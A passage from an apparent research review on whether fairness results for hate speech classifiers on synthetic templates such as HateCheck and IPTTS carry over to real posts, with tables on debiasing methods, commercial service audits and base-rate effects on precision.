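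Four teams submitted 11 systems to both parts. When the systems are matched by team and run number, the two rankings correlate at only about 0.3, even though accuracy on the tweets made up half of the fairness score. The best system in *PoliTeam @ AMI* (Attanasio and Pastor, 2020) came seventh of the 11 on tweets and second on fairness. *fabsam @ AMI* (Fabrizi, 2020) reports a classifier that did very well on tweets but got many template sentences wrong.

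Jigsaw's two entries show the difference most clearly. They scored 0.738 and 0.741 on tweets, but 0.649 and 0.883 on fairness. Jigsaw had also trained the second entry on template sentences from the organisers and on 11,000 Wikipedia sentences containing the identity terms (Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan, 2020, *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2*). If the two entries did equally well on the tweets in the fairness score, their results on the templates must have differed by about 0.47.

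These rankings show that a system can detect misogyny well in tweets and still do badly on a template fairness test. They don't compare synthetic fairness with natural fairness, because the competition measured only detection on the tweets. Most of the identity terms appeared too rarely in the tweets for a fairness comparison, with the exception of "donna" ("woman"). Lees and colleagues report that nearly all their models were much worse at separating misogynous from other texts in the test set when the texts contained this word. On the templates, nine of their ten models had AUCs of at least 0.93 for the same word. They conclude that it is "probably unwise" to judge bias from synthetic data alone.

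The systems also failed on the templates for reasons that may seldom matter on Twitter. Fersini and colleagues found that about 39% of predictions were wrong for sentences about a grandmother, and about 48% for sentences with two rare verbs for beating and torturing. On tweets, common errors included flagging insults to male footballers as misogyny. Results for rare terms were also unstable. When Lees and colleagues trained ten models on different splits of the same data, the AUCs for "nonne" ("grandmothers") ranged from 0.44 to 0.95.

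Elsafoury and colleagues measured fairness on both sets, which allows a more direct test. For each combination of the three attributes and three metrics, a developer could choose the model with the smallest gap. That choice would be the same on the swapped and natural sets in three of the nine cases, the average expected from picking among the three models at random.

The audit's results are somewhat more encouraging. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each service's highest and lowest AUC across the six shared groups. A smaller difference means more equal results.

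| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Perspective | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| Amazon | 18 | 10 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Google | 27 | 15 | 52 |

The services rank in the same order on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, apart from ties. On HateXplain, Microsoft moves from near the bottom to the top, partly because its service did only moderately well on every group. The ranking also depends on which groups the tester includes. Adding Latinx and disabled people raises OpenAI's difference on Civil Comments from 8 to 15 points and moves OpenAI from joint first to joint third.

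Google's service was last or joint last on all three sets, so a synthetic test might help a buyer reject a very uneven product. The evidence is too limited and too mixed to support using one to choose among the rest, because the audit covers only five services and the synthetic set did no better than chance in Elsafoury and colleagues' experiment.

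## Whether debiasing gains carry over to natural text

A developer who debiases a classifier needs the fairness test to show only whether the gap between groups shrank or grew, not how groups or products rank. The test can still mislead, because the debiasing method often uses the same list of identity terms. A classifier can learn to handle those terms in short, plain sentences without treating groups much more equally in real posts.

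Researchers have seen debiasing gains on synthetic tests hold, shrink, vanish and reverse on natural text. Reductions in wrongful flags have mostly carried over, at least in part, when developers debiased the final classifier directly. Gains have been less dependable for missed attacks and for classifiers trained further on posts from a different forum after debiasing.

### Three debiasing methods

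Counterfactual augmentation copies each training comment that contains an identity term, swaps the term for another, and adds the copy to the training data with the original label. If the data contain the toxic comment "Gay people ruin everything", the classifier also learns from "Straight people ruin everything", labeled toxic. With enough copies, every term appears in toxic comments about equally often, so the term itself no longer helps predict toxicity.

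Counterfactual logit pairing changes the training objective instead. Training normally adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the correct labels. Garg and colleagues added a penalty for scoring a comment differently from its swapped copies. The penalty uses logits, the unbounded numbers that a classifier converts into scores between 0 and 1. Let $g(x)$ be the logit for comment $x$, $f(x)$ the score, $y$ the correct label, $J$ the ordinary loss and $\Phi(x)$ the set of swapped copies. Training then minimises

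$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)} \left| g(x) - g(x') \right|.$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much equal treatment counts relative to accuracy. The untreated classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. These scores correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair adds a penalty of $7.8\lambda$. After training with $\lambda = 5$, both sentences scored 0.14 and the penalty was close to zero.

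Explanation regularization needs no swapped copies. It penalises a classifier for relying on identity terms at all. Jin and colleagues measured the importance $\phi(w, x)$ of a word $w$ as the change in the classifier's prediction when they removed the word from text $x$. For a list $\mathcal{W}$ of 25 identity terms, they minimised

$$\ell_c + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap \mathcal{W}} \left\| \phi(w, x) \right\|^2,$$

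where $\ell_c$ is the ordinary loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If removing "Muslim" lowered the prediction for a sentence from 0.6 to 0.2, the importance would be 0.4 and the penalty $0.16\alpha$.

### Wrongful flags on harmless text

Garg and colleagues trained neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested them on template sentences and on comments from a different forum. They also tried "blindness", which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The last two columns show the average difference in error rates between pairs of identity terms on the forum comments.

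| Method | CTF gap, harmless templates | CTF gap, harmless forum comments | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.226 | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
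| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

With λ = 5, logit pairing reduced the CTF gap by 98% on harmless templates and 99% on harmless forum comments, so this gain carried over to natural text. However, the gap in false positive rates on the forum only halved. After logit pairing, swapping the identity term had almost no effect on the score, at least in the short comments used to measure the CTF gap, so most of the remaining gap in false positive rates probably came from the rest of the comments' text.

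The gain was also largely limited to the 35 terms used in training. On harmless forum comments, the CTF gap for terms left out of training fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. A template test that reuses the training terms would not reveal this weakness, which matters because people online use many terms that no developer has listed.

Augmentation had the opposite effect, worsening the template score but reducing the gap in false positive rates on the forum by about a quarter. A developer who relied on the template score would have rejected a change that made the classifier somewhat fairer on the forum.

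Jin and colleagues found that the gains from explanation regularization shrank. They trained RoBERTa on posts from Gab or Stormfront, with and without the regularization penalty, and tested it on IPTTS, on other posts from the same forum and on sentences from the *New York Times*. They also repeated the experiment with half of each forum's data. Each table cell gives the result without the penalty, then with it.

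| Training data | FPRD on IPTTS | FPRD on forum posts | News sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 20.0 → 4.2 (−79%) | 46.4 → 29.3 (−37%) | 27.9% → 18.8% |
| Stormfront | 11.5 → 3.8 (−67%) | 18.1 → 13.4 (−26%) | 26.9% → 16.3% |
| Half of Gab | 21.5 → 4.8 (−78%) | 35.6 → 18.7 (−48%) | 31.5% → 16.0% |
| Half of Stormfront | 11.0 → 3.4 (−69%) | 20.8 → 16.0 (−23%) | 33.7% → 34.8% |

Percentage changes in FPRD are more informative than the raw values, which aren't comparable across test sets. In all four cases, FPRD improved on both the templates and the forum posts, but the percentage improvement was 1.6 to 3 times as large on the templates. In the first case, the gain also came with a drop in the F1 score on Gab posts, from 49.6 to 43.4. Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective similarly produced a clear improvement on templates but much less change on real comments of all lengths.

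### Missed attacks and asymmetric counterfactuals

Logit pairing made Garg and colleagues' classifier less fair in one respect. At λ = 5, the gap in true positive rates on the forum grew from 0.082 to 0.112, so the share of toxic comments it missed varied more across identity terms. Yet the CTF gap on the toxic templates fell from 0.061 to 0.004, an apparent improvement in fairness.

Asymmetric counterfactuals, the swapped pairs that should get different scores, explain part of the problem. A post that tells Mexicans to go back to their own countries is hateful, but the same post about women makes little sense and doesn't attack them for being women. Logit pairing still penalises the classifier for scoring the two posts differently. Training can reduce that penalty by lowering the hateful post's score, which makes the classifier more likely to miss the attack.

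Toxic templates contain few such pairs, so a classifier that ignores identity terms does no worse on a sentence like "I hate all [identity]". In real toxic comments, the identity term often carries part of the meaning. Swapping it changed the untreated classifier's score by 0.241 on average, about four times as much as in toxic templates, though bias may explain some of that difference.

To check this explanation, Garg and colleagues examined comments on which the two classifiers disagreed. The classifier with logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the untreated one caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to have an asymmetric counterfactual. It also caught 20 toxic comments that the untreated one missed, none of them asymmetric. Excluding the 27 asymmetric cases, the debiased classifier still missed a net 36 more toxic comments, so asymmetry explains a substantial part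 of the lost detection but not all of it. The researchers did not break these comments down by group, so the analysis does not directly show why the gap between groups widened.

Garg and colleagues tried to remedy this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer. The classifier still stopped distinguishing between groups in toxic comments, and the CTF gap there fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, and the classifier used those representations for every comment.

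A weaker penalty (λ = 0.05) worked better, narrowing both gaps in error rates on the forum. But its CTF gap on harmless templates was 0.082, compared with 0.004 for λ = 5, so a developer who used those templates to choose λ would have picked λ = 5, which detected attacks on some groups less reliably.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove asymmetric pairs before training. They used the language model GPT-2 to estimate each sentence's likelihood, and kept a swapped copy only if it was at least as likely as the original. Replacing "Muslims" with another group's name in a stereotype about Muslims should make the sentence less likely, so the filter should discard that copy.

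The filter is only a rough guide to meaning. The researchers hid the original term in 500 posts where GPT-2 gave that term the highest likelihood, then asked annotators to choose it from four options. The annotators were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so these posts tended to contain language specific to one group. When annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with the filter only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

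The next table compares ordinary BERT classifiers with two versions of logit pairing. This study calculates the CTF gap from logits, so the gap can exceed 1. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the error rate across identity terms.

| Training data | Method | CTF gap, templates | Spread in false positive rates, news sentences | Spread in true positive rates, forum posts and swapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
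| Gab | None | 1.99 | 6.6 | 38.3 |
| Gab | Pairing for all harmless posts | 1.98 | 7.7 | 39.6 |
| Gab | Filtered pairing | 0.87 | 2.4 | 37.5 |
| Stormfront | None | 1.16 | 11.5 | 40.8 |
| Stormfront | Pairing for all harmless posts | 0.98 | 5.0 | 42.5 |
| Stormfront | Filtered pairing | 0.53 | 2.0 | 42.8 |

Filtered pairing cut the template gap by more than half on both forums. It cut the spread in wrongful flags on news sentences by even more, so that gain carried over to natural text, although edited journalism differs greatly from forum posts. The spread in true positive rates barely changed on Gab and widened slightly on Stormfront. These rates were measured on a mix of real posts and swapped copies, so they are only partial evidence about natural text.

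The full experiment covered seven methods, including the untreated classifier. On Stormfront, methods with smaller template gaps tended to have more equal false positive rates on news sentences (rank correlation 0.72). On Gab there was no such relationship (−0.09). The method with the most equal rates on news sentences had the largest template gap, but it was also the worst at detecting hate speech, so its rates may have been equal because it flagged very little.

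### Further training after debiasing

Developers often fine-tune someone else's classifier on their own platform's data. Jin and colleagues tested whether a debiased model stays debiased after fine-tuning. They first trained RoBERTa with explanation regularization on one set of posts, then replaced its final layer and trained it on a second set without any debiasing penalty.

The debiased classifier can be compared with either a classifier trained only on the second set or one trained in both stages without the penalty. The latter comparison separates the effect of debiasing from the effect of the additional training data. In the last setting, the tweets came from a general collection of abusive posts, and the penalty covered words typical of African American English.

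| Training sets, in order | Measure | Second set only | Both sets, no penalty | Both sets, penalty in first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then Stormfront | FPRD on IPTTS | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| | FPRD on forum posts | 18.1 | 17.8 | 18.0 |
| | News sentences wrongly flagged | 26.9% | 23.0% | 18.8% |
| Stormfront, then Gab | FPRD on IPTTS | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| | FPRD on forum posts | 46.4 | 47.5 | 42.7 |
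| | News sentences wrongly flagged | 27.9% | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Stormfront and tweets, then Gab | FPRD on IPTTS | 20.0 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| | FPRD on forum posts | 46.4 | 45.8 | 47.6 |
| | News sentences wrongly flagged | 27.9% | 27.6% | 31.6% |

Training on Gab with the penalty and then on Stormfront lowered FPRD on IPTTS by 40% compared with training only on Stormfront, but FPRD on Stormfront posts did not change. The same training without the penalty lowered FPRD on IPTTS to 8.3, so about 70% of the improvement there came from the additional training on Gab.

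In the last setting, debiasing appears to have brought no benefit. FPRD on IPTTS fell from 20.0 to 12.3, but the classifier without the penalty reached 12.4, and both measures on natural text were slightly worse after debiasing. A developer who compared only the first and last columns would have credited the penalty with a large gain.

Jin and colleagues reply that the forum result is less reliable because it comes from far fewer texts. They tested on 1,344 Gab posts and 1,998 Stormfront posts, compared with 77,000 sentences in IPTTS, which they call their most reliable measure because of its size. Small samples could hide a modest improvement. However, a large set of templates only makes the template score more precise, and that score could still measure something other than fairness on forum posts. The forum test sets also showed a clear improvement when the researchers applied the penalty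 directly to the final classifier, so they weren't too small to show a large gain.

Thousands of news sentences, written for ordinary readers, provide another check. When the classifier was trained on Gab and then Stormfront, debiasing reduced the share of news sentences wrongly flagged as hateful from 26.9% to 18.8%. In the setting with tweets, the share rose. The evidence that the gains carry over is therefore mixed. This measure also counts all wrongful flags together, so it can't show whether the classifier treats groups more equally.

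The study makes eight hate speech comparisons between classifiers trained with and without first-stage debiasing, where the first training set had no posts from the forum used in the second. Debiasing improved the IPTTS score in six of them. In five of those six, the classifier also flagged fewer news sentences, but FPRD on forum posts improved in only one. Most of the FPRD increases on forum posts were small enough to be due to random differences between training runs, so it is more accurate to say that the gains vanished there than that they reversed.

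One variant improved fairness on synthetic text but worsened it on natural text. Jin and colleagues debiased a classifier on Gab, then froze all but its final layer before training it on Stormfront, expecting this to preserve the benefit. Compared with a classifier trained only on Stormfront, it had a lower FPRD on the synthetic IPTTS test set (8.2 versus 11.5) but a higher FPRD on natural text (25.0 versus 18.1). It also wrongly flagged more news sentences (35.4% versus 26.9%). The researchers suggest that freezing left the classifier too inflexible, so it relied on simple but misleading clues.

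Gains carried over more often when the first training set included posts from the same forum as the second. The IPTTS score improved in seven of eight such comparisons, and FPRD on forum posts also improved in six of those seven, though usually by a smaller percentage. For example, when both sets came from Gab alone, debiasing lowered FPRD from 17.7 to 10.0 on IPTTS and from 37.4 to 34.3 on Gab posts.

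### Training on sentences edited to change the label

Some researchers use "counterfactual" for a different kind of training example. They make the smallest edit that turns a hateful text into a harmless one, or the reverse, and change the label to match. They aim to teach a classifier what makes a text hateful, so that it works better on unfamiliar data. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this training also leads classifiers to flag harmless texts that mention groups.

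Sen and colleagues trained BERT and a simpler word-count model (logistic regression) to detect hate speech or sexism. One version of each used only original texts for training, and the other used a mixture of original and edited texts. They compared the versions' false positive rates on HateCheck and on collected posts containing identity or gender terms. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck cases about women. Each cell shows the false positive rate without edited texts in training, then with them.

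| Task and model | HateCheck | Collected posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.12 → 0.31 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.16 → 0.37 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.19 → 0.29 |

The BERT hate speech model is the clearest reversal in this literature. After debiasing, its false positive rate fell by two-thirds on HateCheck but rose by 7 percentage points on the tweets, where it wrongly flagged about 60 more of the 865 harmless ones. A developer who tested only on HateCheck would have released the debiased version to protect harmless speech about groups, and it would have flagged more of that speech.

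Sen and colleagues found many expressions of affection, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", among the HateCheck sentences that BERT had learned to handle. More than half of the edits in the hate speech training data changed emotional words, which may explain why the model became good at such sentences. Classifiers trained only on edits to identity terms generally produced the most false positives, and the researchers recommend mixing different kinds of edits.

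For the other three models, HateCheck correctly showed that false positives had increased. False negative rates fell on both synthetic and natural text for all four models, so HateCheck predicted the direction of seven of the eight changes. These error rates combine all groups, so the experiment shows whether the models became less likely to flag harmless mentions of groups, but not whether they treated groups more equally.

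### Debiasing studies from 2024 to 2026

Newer studies use more capable language models, but few measure fairness between groups on both synthetic and natural text. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, did so for DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. They started with only 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and added about 30,000 artificial examples. Some came from language models such as Llama 3.1, and others from random edits such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting them.

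The simple edits gave the best F1 score for hateful posts overall. On held-out real posts, the average F1 across seven kinds of target, such as race and religion, rose from 0.62 to 0.69. On HateCheck, the average across its seven groups rose from 0.15 to 0.51. HateCheck correctly indicated an improvement but greatly overstated it, since its gain was about five times the gain on real posts.

Fairness, measured as the difference between the best and worst F1, improved on real posts (from 0.27 to 0.22) but worsened on HateCheck (from 0.15 to 0.24). The difference narrowed on one test and widened on the other for about four-fifths of the 25 augmented versions.

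This apparent reversal depends on how fairness is measured. The original classifier did so badly on HateCheck that its scores for different groups could not differ much. If fairness is instead measured as the worst group's score as a share of the best group's, the simple edits improved it on both tests, from 40% to 62% on HateCheck and from 64% to 72% on real posts. The tests also group people differently. HateCheck has separate results for women and trans people, whom the real data combine under gender, and it has no results for age. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a true reversal.

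Other studies do not fully compare debiasing gains on synthetic and natural text. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* tested four ways to generate swapped copies of Dutch posts, two of which used large language models, and trained a Dutch version of BERT on the copies. The CTF gap fell from 0.36 to at most 0.011 on harmless templates but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on toxic ones.

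Asymmetric test sentences can't easily explain that rise, because templates such as "destroy [identity term]" are hostile to any group. The researchers suspect that unrealistic training copies caused it. For example, GPT-2's likelihood filter accepted a change from "coming out as female" to "coming out as young". The rise may also have occurred because the new classifiers flagged less text in general. On real posts, they correctly identified about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and 81% to 84% of acceptable posts, up from 72%. The study doesn't break these figures down by group, so it doesn't show whether the fairness gain on harmless templates carried over to real posts.

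Evidence on commercial safety tools has the same gap. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) describes a small model that combines the outputs of three existing classifiers. The researchers retrained it on examples balanced across identity groups, giving more weight to groups that the first version had treated badly. After retraining, the variance of hate scores across texts that differed only in identity group was 66% lower. The retrained model was also about 14% better at ranking hateful texts above others on the balanced test set, but 1.8% worse on the original one. The researchers do not report how error rates differed between groups on text that people had posted.

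An indirect measure of bias can improve even when real error rates do not. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) compares tweets in two dialects, so it concerns who wrote a text rather than whom it mentions. Before debiasing, a second program could identify a tweet's dialect with 83% accuracy from the hate speech classifier's internal representations. Debiasing reduced this to below 35% in most cases, which suggests that the classifier had stopped encoding dialect in a form the program could use. Yet the difference in false positive rates between the dialects hardly changed.

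Even a gain on one natural test set may not appear on another. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), counterfactual augmentation reduced individual unfairness, meaning unequal treatment of comparable texts, for every model, dataset and type of bias tested. Results for other methods depended on the dataset. On Civil Comments, causal debiasing reduced gender bias in every model but religious bias in only one, while the other dataset showed the opposite pattern. The researchers warn against judging a debiasing method on a single dataset.

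Developers can also try to debias a large language model by changing its prompt, without any training. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* found that an instruction to be fair consistently reduced individual unfairness. Another prompting technique, "fairness imagination", made two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, more accurate at detecting hate speech but increased their individual unfairness for race and gender. In 2026, Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to their prompt, which also had mixed effects. They measured these effects only on HateCheck, so it is unknown whether the new prompt would help or harm any group on real posts.

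## Why the results differ

The same classifier can look fair on templates and unfair on real posts because its error rates depend on the text in the test set, and synthetic and natural sets contain different kinds of sentences in different proportions. Scores can also differ between two synthetic sources for this reason. On HateBenchSet, Shen and colleagues measured Perspective's F1 as 0.878 on texts by GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on texts by GPT-4. Test sets also differ in how much of their text is hateful, which distorts some fairness metrics but not others.

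### Error rates as weighted averages

As in the earlier formula for the gap between two groups, let $p_g(s)$ be the share of texts about group $g$ that are of kind $s$, here counting only harmless texts. Let $f_g(s)$ be the classifier's false positive rate on that kind. Out of $N$ harmless texts, the classifier flags $N p_g(s) f_g(s)$ of each kind. Adding these up and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\mathrm{FPR}_g = \sum_s p_g(s)\, f_g(s).$$

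The next table shows two invented classifiers. In real posts, 10% of the harmless mentions of group A are quoted abuse, compared with 50% for group B. The templates contain only plain self-description. Each cell gives the false positive rate for group A, then for group B.

| | Plain self-description | Quoted abuse | Templates | Real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 2%, 2% | 30%, 30% | 2%, 2% | 4.8%, 16.0% |
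| Classifier 2 | 4%, 2% | 35%, 30% | 4%, 2% | 7.1%, 16.0% |

Classifier 1 treats the two groups equally, as in the earlier example of Canadians and Muslims, but the groups differ more in their mix of sentences, so a gap again appears on real posts. Classifier 2 is harsher on A for both kinds of sentence, and the templates correctly show this, yet B still fares worse on real posts. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Because of it, a synthetic test and a natural test can rank the groups in opposite orders even when neither contains a mistake.

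The opposite can also happen, with a large gap on templates and almost none on real posts. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" and 20% of the same sentences about Christians, but 3% of all other harmless posts about either group. A test set made up of such sentences shows a gap of 60 percentage points. If such sentences make up one in 200 harmless real posts about each group, the classifier flags 3.4% of harmless posts about Muslims and 3.1% of those about Christians.

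Real classifiers' performance varies as much across kinds of sentence as that of the invented ones. Röttger and colleagues obtained the following figures by testing Perspective with HateCheck.

| Kind of harmless sentence | Cases | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 126 | 15.9% |
| Praise of a group | 189 | 46.0% |
| Objection that refers to hate speech | 141 | 81.6% |
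| Objection that quotes hate speech | 173 | 84.4% |
| Negated hate, such as "No [identity] deserves to die" | 133 | 96.2% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 65% of the sentences across all five kinds. If its error rate for each kind stayed the same, it would wrongly flag 23% of a set with nine neutral mentions for every quotation, and 50% of a set with equal numbers of each. If sentences about one group had the first mix and sentences about another had the second, the groups' error rates would differ by 27 points even if the group named had no effect on Perspective's decisions.

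There is some evidence that the mix of harmless text varies between groups. *Thou shalt not hate* (2018) examines 6,898 comments that object to hate against Jewish, Black or LGBT people. Humour was more common in comments defending LGBT people, and a friendly tone was more common in those defending Jews. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) lists mentioning toxic phrases as a known source of false positives, so classifiers should wrongly flag more harmless posts about groups whose defenders quote more abuse.

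The large errors on quotations in HateCheck matter less if people seldom quote abuse, which may be the case. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tested whether quotation explained the high toxicity scores of replies that opposed hate speech. Deleting the quoted text and replacing slurs with "person" made little difference to the average score. In that community, these errors would have added little to the overall error rate.

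### Unequal error rates without unequal treatment

A gap on natural text need not be a fault that better training could remove. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when a predictive model should have equal error rates across groups. They distinguish two ways in which groups can differ:

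- Under label shift, the groups have different base rates, but texts with the same label are alike across groups. A model that doesn't use group membership then has the same false positive and true positive rates for every group.
- Under presentation shift, the base rates are equal, but texts with the same label differ between groups. Even the best possible model will then generally have unequal error rates.

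Hate speech classifiers never meet the first condition exactly, because the text itself names the group, though templates come close to meeting it. Real posts combine both kinds of shift, so one should expect unequal error rates on them.

To separate the causes, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole dataset until it has the same mix as one group, then compare that group's result with the reweighted average. Applied to kinds of sentence, the comparison is

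$$T_g = \mathrm{FPR}_g - \sum_s p_g(s)\, \bar f(s),$$

where $\bar f(s)$ is the false positive rate on kind $s$ for all groups together. For the first invented classifier, $T_g$ is zero for both groups, so the mix of sentences explains the entire gap. For the second, with equal numbers of posts about each group, it is +1.1 points for A and −1.1 for B. This recovers the template result from natural text, provided someone has sorted the posts by kind.

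A value of zero shows only that the group's name isn't responsible. The classifier still harms people who write about B, who lose over three times as many harmless posts as people who write about A. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that their comparison can't separate unavoidable errors from those of a badly trained model. The first classifier might need only more training examples of quoted abuse, which would help B far more than A.

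### Testing on a random day of tweets

HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of 240,000 tweets, shows how much real posts differ from the usual test sets. The 36 annotators first practised on batches of 100 posts until they agreed well enough. All three annotators of each tweet then gave the same label to 93.4% of tweets, though high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all tweets are plainly harmless. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, with a range from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

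Tonneau and colleagues tested each classifier on the random tweets, HateCheck and collections of published academic datasets. They measured average precision. Its mean across classifiers, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

The table gives Perspective's average precision, in percent, for the six languages that have a version of HateCheck.

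| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1 | 58.9 | 10.1 |
| French | 96.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| German | 96.0 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Spanish | 96.0 | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| Portuguese | 94.6 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Arabic | 89.6 | 18.7 | 10.2 |

Scores on HateCheck were much higher than scores on random tweets, but they put the languages in roughly the same order. The rank correlation between the two is 0.81, compared with −0.09 between the academic datasets, which are mostly real posts, and random tweets. Six languages are too few to be confident about either figure. Still, real posts gathered by keyword or topic aren't necessarily a better guide than templates.

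### What random tweets contain that templates lack

To see what went wrong, Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each language or country scored highest. On average, 32.3% of these tweets were offensive but not hateful, and in five of the twelve samples, offensive tweets of this kind outnumbered hateful ones.

HateCheck has about nine hateful cases for every case of abuse or swearing that attacks no protected group. On Twitter, however, offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Perspective wrongly flagged 10 of HateCheck's 65 insults against individuals (15%), which hardly affects its overall score. At the same rate, on a platform with ten such insults for every hateful post, it would wrongly flag about 150 insults for every 100 hateful posts.

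Other high-scoring tweets quoted or reported hate speech. One asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. HateCheck also tests quoted hate speech, but its quotations come with an explicit objection, such as a statement that the quoted words are hurtful. In real quotations, the writer's view of the quoted words is often less clear.

Many tweets, especially replies, could not be judged without the conversation around them. A reply that says "illegal migrants, they say it themselves" may be an attack or a report of what someone else said. HateCheck excludes such unclear cases. Annotators had also disagreed more often about the hateful tweets that classifiers missed, so a test made only of clear cases leaves out many of the texts on which classifiers fail.

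Length may also matter, though Tonneau and colleagues didn't test it. HateCheck sentences average about nine words, and retraining Perspective helped mostly with short comments. In a longer post, more words besides the identity term can affect a classifier's score, so a gap measured on short sentences can be larger or smaller than the gap on longer posts.

### Different targets and different definitions

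The targets of hate also differ between test sets and real posts. Political groups were among the most common targets in HateDay, accounting for up to 66% of hateful tweets in German, but academic datasets contain much less political hate. Tonneau and colleagues found that average precision on the tweets was higher for languages and countries where the targets in academic datasets more closely matched those in the tweets (correlation 0.76). The number of labelled examples was not significantly correlated with performance (−0.47).

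With only twelve languages and countries, the correlation is suggestive at best, and part of it may come from the metric. Average precision rises with the share of hateful text, and India, which had well-matched targets and the highest score, also had the largest share of hateful text. Nigeria doesn't fit this pattern. A classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9% there, although only 0.3% of the tweets were hateful.

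HateCheck's definition of hate speech differs even more, because it treats political groups as unprotected. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful, whereas HateDay labels "Greens are vermin" hateful. A classifier that followed HateCheck's definition perfectly would miss one of the largest categories of hate in HateDay. Some of the disagreement between the two sets therefore comes from how they define hate speech.

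*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, enlarged the collection to 540,000 tweets and used a narrower definition of hate speech that followed Twitter's policy at the time. Under this definition, the main targets were ethnic and national groups, followed by gender, and an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the eight languages. Perspective's average precision stayed low, at 11% in English, 31% in French and 2% in Turkish. Leaving out political hate may have made the task easier, but it also made hateful tweets rarer, which by itself lowers average precision.

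### How the base rate changes the score

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really hateful. With base rate $\pi$ and true positive rate TPR, it equals

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In HateCheck, 2,563 of the 3,728 cases (68.8%) are hateful. The classifier would flag 2,307 of them and 58 of the 1,165 harmless ones, a precision of 98%. Among 10,000 random tweets, 70 of them hateful, it would flag 63 hateful tweets and about 497 harmless ones, a precision of 11%. Under the stricter definition of the 2026 study, the same error rates would give a precision of 5%.

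Average precision has the same weakness. To calculate it, a tester sorts the texts by score, finds the precision at the position of each hateful text and takes the mean. Sorting the texts at random gives an average precision close to the base rate, which is about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The average of 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore only about 1.3 times the random result, while the 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times the random result.

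The lower base rate of hate in the English tweets could explain nearly all of Perspective's drop in average precision, from 95.1% on the English HateCheck to 10.1% on the tweets. This is a rough estimate that assumes the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an average precision of 95.1% on HateCheck. If the curves stay the same but only 0.4% of texts are hateful, as in the tweets, average precision falls to about 12%.

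The estimate depends heavily on the assumed curves. Another common shape gives 44%, in which case harder text would explain a substantial part of the drop. But the bell curves do fit one other result. They imply that half of all hateful texts score higher than about 97% of harmless ones, and the 2026 study found half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores, on average across languages.

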